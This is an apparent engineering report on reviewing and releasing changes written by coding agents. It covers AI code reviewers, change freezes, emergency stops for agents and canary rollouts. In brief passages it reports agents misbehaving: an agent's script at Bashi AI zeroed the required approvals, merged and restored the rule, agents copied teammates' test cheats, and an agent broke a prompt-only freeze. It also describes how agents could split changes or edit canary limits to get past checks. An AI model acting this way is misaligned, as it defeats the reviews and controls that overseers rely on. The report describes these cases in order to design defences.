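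Approving without reading is harder to measure, because GitHub records the approval but not what the reviewer read. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites research that put the rate of shallow reviews at 14%. One of Bashi AI's engineers said of agent-built changes, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study in which agents' code contained more redundancy than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. If tidy code makes reviewers less suspicious, agents' changes may need a closer reading than they appear to.

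### Who counts as the second person?

When an agent writes a change, the second reviewer could be the person who prompted it, a colleague, or another AI.

| Second reviewer | Finding mistakes | Stopping one person from acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who prompted the agent | Knows what the change was for, but may not notice that the request itself was wrong | No |
| Another person | Can question the request as well as the code, given time to read | Yes |
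| The same model in a new session | Finds many coding faults, but may share the author's misunderstandings | Partly, if the author can't control the reviewer |
| A different model | Finds some faults the first model misses | Partly, if the author can't control the reviewer |

If a project requires approvals, the approval of a developer who asked GitHub's agent, Copilot, for a change doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. If it did, the developer could request, approve and release a change with nobody else involved. The developer should still read the result, since they know best what the request meant.

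Such a rule works only if the platform can distinguish people from agents. At Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead, agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. The company required approval from an account other than the author's, and from 3 October 2026 all 263 merges into the main version met that rule, excluding automated updates of outside components. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change was also marked as agent work.

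Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so it is unclear how many of the 71 merges lacked a human decision. The same account could also change the review rule. On 29 September an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later.

Bashi AI has three engineers, and perhaps few companies give agents this much freedom. But any company whose agents use developers' accounts could have the same gap without noticing it. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities and counting approvals only from a list of named people. Bashi AI had not yet tried either measure.

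### How many faults AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. They gave AI reviewers the change that introduced each bug, without telling them it contained one. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. A reviewer using Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

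Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs, which is the best evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to a human one. The benchmark can't show whether the AI or the human reviewers are better, because the human score of 50% follows from how Yang and colleagues assembled the bugs.

AI reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as people. Their odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change (on a log scale), so limiting batch size should help them too. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider system.

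A review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes, so 400 reviews a day would cost about $1,200. But each review contained about six findings, and somebody would have to check whether each of the day's 2,500 findings was right. At one minute per finding, this would take about 42 hours, a third of the time needed to review everything by hand. The 71.9% figure also includes no penalty for false alarms.

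Older models did much worse on another benchmark. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems tested, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about a third of 174 known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore badly overestimate it. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing reviewers on known defects and using them to assist people rather than to decide what merges.

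AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements. If another agent then changes the code in response to the review, it can introduce a fault.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured how often this happens on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer read another model's program and wrote a final version without running it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by Codex GPT-5.5, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke five that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. These problems are shorter than most real changes, and many AI reviewers, unlike those in the study, only comment or can run the tests. Still, a company that lets a reviewer edit code should count both its repairs and the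 faults it introduces.

### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a fault, or be too lenient. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites research showing that language models favour their own output. Song planted 150 errors in 10 pieces of code and 20 tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%.

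That doesn't prove that the improvement came from using different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song is also the only author and could not fully verify some records of the same-model reviews.

Adding AI reviewers gives less protection than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of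 about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Neither panel reviewed pull requests, so the exact numbers may not carry over to code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. The errors of two excellent reviewers may therefore overlap more than those of two mediocre ones, though the excellent pair will miss fewer faults overall.

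Whether a different product reviews an agent's work depends largely on which tool wrote it. When an AI reviewed a pull request by Copilot, the reviewer was Copilot 95.7% of the time, according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Changes by Claude Code and Cursor went almost entirely to other companies' reviewers. Product names only roughly indicate whether the author and reviewer use different models, because Copilot can run models from several developers and two products may use the same model.

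Review mistakes can also affect later work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat nearly always cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only cut copying from 96% to 68%. Better detection wouldn't have solved the problem either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet its rejections left a third of agents still cheating.

Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection labels did. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 when an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, and to two after a second warning. A reviewer who rejects a cheat should therefore explain why where other agents will read it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so the need for warnings depends on the model.

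### Amazon's 90-day reset

After the outages in its online shop in March 2026, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, according to NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents. Engineers had to have two people review each change before making it. They also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool and an automated system that enforced Amazon's reliability rules.

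Amazon's denial that it set new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools can still be true, because the reported rule depends on which system a change affects, not on who or what wrote the code. Such a rule is also easier to enforce. At Bashi AI, 428 of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents carried no marker of agent work, so a rule for AI-written changes would have missed most of them.

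The 5 March outage is a weak argument for adding reviewers. According to the documents, a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders. A second reviewer can't catch a change that bypasses review, so the useful part of the reset for that failure is whatever stops an engineer from deploying without approval.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each finds half of all faults. If they work independently, two reviewers leave 25 faults in every 100, compared with 50 for one. If the second finds only a fifth of what the first missed, 40 remain. Either way, reading time doubles to 267 hours a day for 400 changes, and each reviewer may read less carefully while counting on the other.

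The 90 days would have ended around June 2026. Amazon changed review, documentation and automated checks together, so even a sharp fall in incidents would not show how much the extra reviewer contributed.

### What the rules on separation of duties require

Separation of duties means that no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. The main rules differ in how far they apply this to software changes.

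| Rule | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that handle clients' data | Changes that the company authorises, tests and approves in a controlled way; no explicit two-person rule |
| SLSA, a framework for protecting the software supply chain (working draft) | Two trusted persons agree to each change to a protected branch |
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | Review before release, by someone other than the author if the review is manual, and documented approval of changes |
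| Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on company accounts | Effective internal controls over financial reporting; no specific rule on code review |

Under SOC 2 and Sarbanes-Oxley, a company largely chooses its own controls and then has to show that they work. Bashi AI, for example, chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence for SOC 2. A company that has told its auditor that a second person approves every change can't replace that person with a model without telling the auditor. Manji proposes telling the auditor about approvals that agents submit, and backing each one with a record that someone with authority made the decision. No auditor has yet assessed that proposal.

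Since September 2026, GitHub has let approval from its AI, Copilot, count towards a project's required approvals, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A developer and Copilot would not meet SLSA's draft requirement for two people. PCI DSS allows automated code review, but authorised people must still approve the change.

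An AI approval is also weaker protection against a dishonest author, even if a separate team controls the reviewer's settings. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when the author adds new code, but the author can ask for another review. If the reviewer lets a disguised malicious change through 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an author who rewords the change and tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it approved. A colleague would probably become suspicious well before the twentieth attempt. A company that counts AI approvals should therefore limit the number of attempts and send repeated rejections to a person.

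## Does a change freeze prevent incidents?

A change freeze holds back good and bad changes alike, so nobody has to tell them apart. Incidents probably become rarer while it lasts. It is less clear whether a freeze prevents them or only postpones them, since the bad changes are still pending when it ends.

### Quiet weeks at Facebook

Google found that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*. If so, a freeze that stopped every change could prevent at most about 70% of outages. *Incidents*, an analysis of one sample of incidents, attributes only about a third of customer impact to changes, though changes were still the most common trigger. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of outages and the second is a share of customer impact.

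*Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) reports that Facebook had fewer incidents when engineers stopped making changes. Incidents were substantially less frequent on Saturdays and Sundays, although traffic was the same all week. In one six-month period, the only weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees were supposed to write reviews of their colleagues. If two incident-free weeks had fallen at random among the 26, the chance of getting those two would have been 1 in 325, though Maurer explained the pattern after seeing it.

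Staff were busy with other things during these periods, not under a change freeze. Most of the incidents were also too minor for users to notice. If postponed changes cause incidents on Monday, a quiet weekend may not reduce the total.

A freeze also does not remove faults that are already in production. In June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage caused by code it had deployed two weeks earlier. The faulty part didn't run until a policy change triggered it, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*. A freeze that began on 1 June and covered only code would not have prevented the outage.

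### What happens when the freeze ends

Suppose the online shop's agents produce 100 changes a day and the shop freezes production for the ten days before Christmas. When the freeze ends, 1,000 changes are waiting. At the 1.6% incident rate in the FCA's records, 16 of them would cause incidents, which the freeze would have delayed until January.

A freeze that only delays incidents can still be worthwhile. If an incident costs £50,000 before Christmas and £10,000 afterwards, delaying 16 of them saves £640,000, or £640 for each delayed change. The freeze pays for itself if delaying a change costs less than £640 on average and releasing the backlog causes no extra incidents.

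Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that slowing down after an outage makes systems more likely to break. This is plausible, because a freeze delays fixes and, like an approval queue, makes batches of changes larger. But there is little data on failure rates after a freeze. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, call the research on freezes scant, and their production results from Meta cover only the freezes themselves. A fairer test would count incidents from the first day of a freeze until the backlog had cleared, then compare the total with a similar period without a freeze.

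### Patching and waiting in November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 showed how risky hurried changes can be. On 17 November, an internal network for classified information at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed urgent patching of vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the vulnerabilities. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a congressional official's remark that organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once".

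Patching doesn't clearly explain the other outages. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine incidents from that week, with explicit reports of vulnerability patching only for the NSA's. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes data scientist Vasant Dhar complaining that nobody had "fully explained anything". Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer, so a November freeze would have come too late to keep that defect out.

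A freeze can also increase risk if it delays security patches. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* that Microsoft patched a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026, at least one of which attackers were already exploiting. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's warning that attackers use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes. A company that delays installing a published patch may therefore be in more danger than before the patch came out.

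Software makers also have less time to fix security flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, will publish the details of each one 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, and will shorten this period to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). A ten-day freeze takes up a ninth of a 90-day period but a third of a 30-day one. A freeze therefore needs an exception for security fixes, which still need tests and a staged rollout.

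The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a narrower freeze. On 13 November, a newly installed router in Arkansas set off a flood of connection attempts that disrupted 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres. The FAA grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. It then paused installing that type of router and switched off those already in place, according to *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (Funk and Freking, 2026). This is sensible while the cause is unknown, but it leaves the network relying on 25-year-old routers, the same equipment the flood had overwhelmed.

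### Freezing when the error budget runs out

An error budget ties a freeze to how much a service has failed. The company sets a reliability target, such as working 99.9% of the time over any 30 days. The remaining 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of downtime, is the budget. Each outage uses some of it, and partial outages count in proportion. When the budget is gone, the team may release only urgent fixes and work that makes the service more reliable.

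Suppose the shop is down for 30 minutes on day 3. A bad canary then breaks checkout for a tenth of customers for 50 minutes, which counts as five minutes of downtime. That leaves 8.2 minutes of error budget, so a 20-minute outage on day 18 starts a freeze. The freeze ends around day 33, when the first outage drops out of the 30-day window and its 30 minutes return to the budget.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from Google's book on reliability engineering, explains that the aim is no longer "zero outages". Developers and reliability engineers instead try to use the error budget, the amount of unreliability a service is allowed, to launch features as fast as possible, which gives both a reason to use staged rollouts. This incentive acts on people, but an agent loses nothing when releases stop, so the team that assigns its work has to bear the consequences.

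Also, only measured failures count against the budget, so the overwritten orders would use none of the 43.2 minutes if the website stayed up. The freeze starts after the damage, so changes made fast enough can exceed the budget before anyone notices.

### Freezing only the risky changes

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious incident. Meta records which change triggered each past incident and trains a statistical model to find what those changes had in common. In the version that Mockus and colleagues describe, the best predictors were whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier incident, whether it touched core code, and how many lines it altered. Managers decide what share of changes to hold back during a freeze, and that share determines the cut-off score. Whoever wrote a held change can give a reason for releasing it anyway, and may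 need approval.

Meta had previously asked experts to name the riskiest parts of the code. In a test on historical data, holding back changes to those parts would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of incidents, not much better than the 27.3% that random selection would catch. The model would have caught 60.8% of incidents while holding back the same number of changes.

In winter 2023, the model held back 16% of changes. Developers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes went out and serious incidents fell by 52%. Serious incidents per released change therefore fell by about 66%.

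The model probably doesn't explain all of that improvement. In the historical test, after 27.3% of changes were held back, the remaining 72.7% accounted for 39.2% of the incidents. That is 46% fewer incidents per released change than with no freeze, whereas Meta was comparing one freeze with another. Something else had probably improved, or the previous winter had been unusually bad.

Meta has since moved to language models. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), these models caught between 1.05 and 1.52 times as many incidents as the older statistical model. Meta (2025) reports that the score has helped it eliminate major code freezes. It also reports that developers released more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of incidents. The score covers code, and Meta's models for configuration changes are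 at an earlier stage.

Amazon's Prime Video, which blocks every deployment during live events, has tested a similar model on past changes. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), the model identified 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. Prime Video had not yet tested it during live events.

A risk score can't fully replace a total freeze when an outage would be intolerable. If the score were as accurate as the one in Meta's historical test, holding back the riskiest 273 of the shop's 1,000 changes would postpone about ten of the 16 incidents. Freezing the other 727 would postpone about six more and save another £240,000, or about £330 per change. So the shop should freeze everything only if delaying a low-risk change costs less than about £330.

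Agents could weaken the score by splitting a large change into pieces that each pass, or by writing convincing reasons for exceptions. A person should therefore have to approve exceptions. A model trained on people's changes may also be less accurate on agents' changes, especially if it relies on the author's experience with the files, as Meta's did. Prime Video's model uses only the change itself, which avoids the problem with author experience but not the others.

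### An emergency stop for agents

An agent can violate a freeze that exists only as an instruction in its prompt, as the Replit case showed. An enforced freeze blocks agents from the deployment pipeline and revokes their production credentials.

An emergency stop works like a change freeze, but it takes effect without notice and for all agents at once. To prepare, the company puts the agents' separate identities in one group. The pipeline and the cloud platform check the group's permissions at every action. If they checked only at login, an agent that was already logged in could keep working after the stop. When an on-call engineer presses the stop, the platform blocks all actions by the group, cancels its queued deployments and ends its open sessions. People keep their access, and automated rollback runs under an identity outside the group so that the stop doesn't disable it.

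The stop could also trigger automatically, for example when three agent-written changes fail within an hour. With 100 changes a day spread around the clock and a 1.6% failure rate, unrelated failures would trigger it only about once a year. More frequent automatic stops would suggest a common cause, such as a faulty model update or an instruction that several agents misread.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At 100 changes a day, an agent deploys about once every 14 minutes, so the stop would usually take effect before the next deployment. It would have been too slow to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

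Halting the model's output is also more drastic than withdrawing deployment rights, because an agent without those rights can still work on its branch. Withdrawing them is therefore a less disruptive response to a weak suspicion of bad code. If an agent is searching for credentials, halting its output is safer. Neither measure necessarily interrupts a command that a database is already running, so the company should rehearse stopping an agent and check what keeps running.

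### Releasing 1,000 waiting changes

While production is frozen, agents can keep producing changes without extra effort from anyone. After the shop's ten-day freeze, it has 1,000 changes to release, and another 100 arrive every day. If it goes back to releasing 100 a day, the backlog stays at 1,000.

| Changes released per day | Days to clear the backlog | Expected incidents per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
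| 100 | Never | 1.6 |
| 125 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.2 |

The incident figures assume that a change doesn't become riskier while it waits. That is optimistic, because the shop may have changed since the agent tested its code. Before releasing each change, the pipeline should apply it to the current version of the shop and rerun the tests. If the agent has to edit the code to make it fit, the change also needs a new review.

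The safe release rate depends on how many changes can have their own canary. Suppose the shop has 20 separate systems, releases only during an eight-hour working day, and watches each canary for an hour, the minimum in the AWS pipeline. With one canary at a time per system, it can release at most 160 changes a day, so it could sustain 150 but would have to shorten the checks or bundle changes to reach 200.

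The shop should release security fixes first and discard changes that nobody needs any more, such as a banner for a Christmas sale. It can also keep the backlog small by having agents spend the freeze improving tests and investigating old bugs. If they produce only 40 changes a day for production, 400 will be waiting at the end. At 150 releases a day, the shop would clear those in eight days instead of 20. Holding back only risky changes would help even more. In Meta's winter freeze, about 10% of changes stayed blocked after exceptions. The same share would leave the shop with a backlog of roughly 100 changes, which it could clear in two days.

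## What does staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

A staged rollout is best at catching faults that quickly cause errors or delays on a busy service. It is less likely to catch faults that take days to appear or cause no errors, and it can't stop a change that skips the stages. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare each caused a worldwide outage in 2024 or 2025 by sending data or configuration everywhere at once, although Google and Cloudflare already released their software in stages.

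### Comparing the canary with a control group

Suppose the shop's checkout runs on 100 machines and an agent's fix has passed its tests. The rollout software installs the fix on one machine, the canary, and sends it 1% of customers' requests. The other 99 machines keep the old version and serve as the control group. After an hour, the software compares the canary's failed requests and response times with the control group's. If the canary is worse, the rollout stops. Otherwise, the fix goes to ten machines, then to half, then to all of them.

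The comparison needs a control group because errors rise and fall for reasons other than the release. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a release, since for a Monday release that would mean comparing weekend customers with weekday ones. Error rates for the whole service can also hide a failing canary. In Google's example, a canary that gets 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which can be mistaken for normal variation.

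Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, sends new software first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2026). Each team sets the limits for its own service. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a service that must return errors for less than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes.

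A feature flag is a switch in the code that turns a behaviour on or off without a new deployment. The shop could install the new checkout on all 100 machines with the flag off, then turn it on for 1% of customers. Unlike a staged deployment, which controls which machines have the new code, a flag controls which customers use it. But changing a flag also changes production, so flag changes need stages too. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled a feature flag, and the resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

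### How long a fault can hide

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests an hour and normally fails 0.1% of them. A 1% canary receives 10,000 requests an hour and should have about ten errors. The count varies by chance, so the company has to choose how many errors will stop the rollout. If the limit is 20 in an hour, and errors occur independently, the odds are as follows.

| Change | Canary's error rate | Expected errors in an hour | Chance of stopping the rollout |
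| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 0.1% | 10 | 0.3% |
| Slightly faulty | 0.11% | 11 | 0.9% |
| Triples the errors | 0.3% | 30 | 98% |

The limit catches nearly every fault that triples the error rate, but almost never catches one that adds a single error an hour on the canary. The canary would have to run for more than five days to have an 80% chance of detecting the small fault without more false alarms. A 10% canary would need about 13 hours, but would expose ten times as many customers. If the small fault goes undetected, it will cause 100 extra failed requests an hour once it reaches every machine.

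The fault that triples the errors would cause 2,000 extra failed requests an hour if it were released to everyone at once, but only 20 with the canary. If 100,000 customers each send ten requests an hour, the full release exposes all of them and the canary exposes 1,000, provided each customer stays on one version. If the platform picks a version at random for every request, about 9,600 customers (1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%) will use the canary at least once in the hour. The number of failed requests is the same, but more customers may notice one.

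The same method hardly works on a service with little traffic. At 1,000 requests an hour, a 1% canary would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to receive 10,000 requests. It can still catch a change that breaks every request, since ten failures in a row are hard to miss. To detect subtler problems, the company needs a much larger canary or artificial requests. Google notes that artificial requests can be dangerous on a billing system because they might charge real credit cards.

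False alarms also add up. The limit of 20 stops a sound change about once in 290 canaries, so a company with 100 changes a day would see a false alarm about every three days. With ten independent measurements, each with the same false-alarm rate, it would see three or four a day. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes false alarms more frequent. Operators may start to ignore a canary that often fails for no good reason, so Google recommends perhaps a dozen measurements at most, chosen for how closely they match problems that users notice.

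### Microsoft's and Google's results

The most detailed results come from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which had more than 300 rollouts a day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that monitors rollouts and stops those it links to new faults. Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' host machines. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, which implies about 13 false alarms. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of suspect rollouts before they reached full production, and Li and colleagues report that no bad rollout of this kind caused a major outage.

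Gandalf also evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults, so it caught 37 of 39 faults, or about 95%. The paper reports this figure as 99.8%, which is closer to the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed no faults.

These results are strong, but Gandalf's own developers reported them and could count only the missed faults that somebody later noticed. They also had no comparable part of Azure running without Gandalf, so they can't say how many of the 155 failures the older monitoring would have caught.

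Google's system evaluates far more changes, but less detail has been published about it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that the system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and has "likely prevented hundreds" of serious outages, but gives no false-alarm rate. Google teams that don't use the service have noticeably more serious outages, though teams that do use it may be more careful in other ways. Its developers considered letting some changes that failed canary analysis go ahead to measure the harm, but expected the result to be too noisy.

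The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which promotes a canary tool. This share is much lower than Gandalf's 95%, mainly because it is out of all incidents, including those not caused by a release.

At Microsoft and Google, people sometimes overruled a correct alarm. One Azure team dismissed an alarm from Gandalf as irrelevant and moved its update to the next stage. Gandalf raised the same alarm there, and the team found that the fault was real. Davidovič and Beyer describe incidents in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. A pipeline should therefore not let an agent overrule a failed canary on its own.

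### Three changes that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. One rule checked a 21st input, but the software on each machine supplied only 20, so the machine crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update disabled millions of devices. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the fault went undetected through testing and several earlier updates because none of them had required a particular value for the 21st input.

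CrowdStrike did not release these rules in stages. A small canary would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because a machine crashed the next time Windows triggered the new rule. But a crashed machine can't report errors, so the rollout software would have had to count a missing report as a failure. CrowdStrike has since added stages with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose where and when they receive such updates.

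Google rolled out the code behind its June 2025 cloud outage region by region, but the code lay dormant for two weeks until new policy data triggered it on 12 June. The data contained blank fields that the code couldn't handle. Google's database copied the data around the world "within seconds" (company report, quoted in Willison 2025), and the code crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished rolling out an off switch within 40 minutes, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

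Google faults the code for lacking a feature flag and proper error handling, in a passage quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025). A flag would have contained the outage only if the bad data had arrived while the new feature was on in just a few regions. If Google had turned the feature on everywhere during the two quiet weeks, every region would still have crashed. Rolling out the data gradually would have been a more reliable safeguard, and thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* reports that Google promised to improve how such data spreads. Surfing Complexity ranks data changes as scarier than code or configuration changes.

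Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions, which more than doubled the number of entries in a file used to recognise bots. Cloudflare sent a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The software that read the file had room for 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare (2025) reports that most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

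The database change was going out gradually. Every five minutes, the network received a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The gradual rollout didn't limit the damage, because each file went to the whole network at once. It also made the cause harder to find, because websites recovered and then failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

On 5 December, another instant configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026, the company had built a tool called Snapstone that releases configuration gradually, with the same monitoring and automatic reversal it uses for software releases. Cloudflare writes that this now applies "in most cases", so some configuration changes may still spread instantly.

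### Faults that a healthy canary can hide

One update to Azure's network software crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation because an upgrade script had missed one version of the hardware. The update would have passed an hour-long canary. Gandalf caught the fault because it examines the 30 days around a deployment as well as the first hour. A fault that appears only under heavy load can also easily pass a canary that runs at night.

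A change can also give wrong results without causing any errors. The mistaken fix that made delivery free on a customer's second order of the day would look healthy, because checkout would be fast and every order would go through. If one order in 20 is a repeat, average delivery income per order would fall from £4.00 to £3.80 in the canary. The shop would notice only if it was measuring delivery income.

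Comparing the canary with a control group can miss corrupted data, because the two groups usually share a database. If the canary writes records that neither version can read, errors rise in both groups and the canary looks no worse. Google therefore recommends checking fixed limits for the service as well as the difference between the groups. Even when the canary fails and the rollout stops, the damaged records remain.

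A security hole causes no errors until someone exploits it. A 1% canary also may not limit the harm to 1% of customers, since an attacker who gets in through one machine may be able to copy the whole database. The useful checks for security faults therefore come before the rollout.

Direct actions skip the stages too, but a company can build stages for many of them. The command to correct 2,000 orders could change 20 first and continue only after a separate program has checked those totals. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe what happens without the check. A faulty clean-up task began gradually deleting the records of all the internet address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about a quarter of the blocks had gone offline. Cloudflare now plans an automatic "circuit breaker" for changes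 that spread too quickly or too widely. The equivalent for an agent would be a database tool that limits it to changing 20 records until the check has passed.

### Many canaries at once

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused an alarm. Large companies had trouble following this advice even before coding agents. In Azure, about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) received several deployments in a day. Cloudflare recently deployed one of its systems more than 50 times in a week, often starting a release before the previous one had finished.

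Gandalf separates overlapping updates by comparing where and when faults occur. A fault counts as evidence that an update is to blame if it follows the update on the same machine, and as evidence that it isn't if the fault came first. Gandalf then ignores any update that was being deployed to fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault. For example, if 100 machines crashed, and 90 had just received update A and 40 had just received update B, Gandalf would ignore B and treat A as the suspected cause.

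This works only if the updates reach different machines or arrive at different times. If an agent's two changes always go out together, the company can't separate their effects. It could give each change its own randomly chosen canary group, but with 50 changes in progress at once, each on a random 1% of customers, about 40% of customers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would be using at least one unproven change. The company would also learn little about pairs of changes that work separately but fail together.

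Running one canary at a time avoids these problems, but if each takes an hour, a system can release at most 24 changes a day. A busy service can go faster by using a larger canary for a shorter time. In the earlier example, a 6% canary receives 10,000 requests in ten minutes, as many as a 1% canary receives in an hour. It would detect a tripled error rate after about the same number of failed requests, and the system could release up to 144 changes a day. But slow faults would have less time to appear, so the company would need to keep monitoring each change after its full release.

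Each alarm also holds up the queue. Cloudflare says that when a failure stops its configuration pipeline, other configuration changes have to wait. At 144 releases a day, even one false alarm in 290 canaries would stop the queue every two days. A company that relied on people to restart it could lose much of the time it had gained.

### Keeping the limits out of the agent's hands

If an agent's change keeps failing its canary, the agent could raise the error limit from 0.1% to 1% instead of fixing the fault. As with tests, the limits should be kept where the agent can't edit them. At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service defines its measurements, limits and rollout plan. That makes sense when the team knows the service well, but if an agent does much of the team's work, a person should approve any change to those settings.

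Google separates the two jobs more strictly. One tool carries out the rollout and requests a verdict from the Canary Analysis Service, which can't change production. The service returns only "pass" or "fail", with no score for the rollout tool to interpret. But it also adapts to past observations, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that if someone keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal. An agent could retry all night, so the pipeline should cap its attempts, as with AI approvals, and then call a person.

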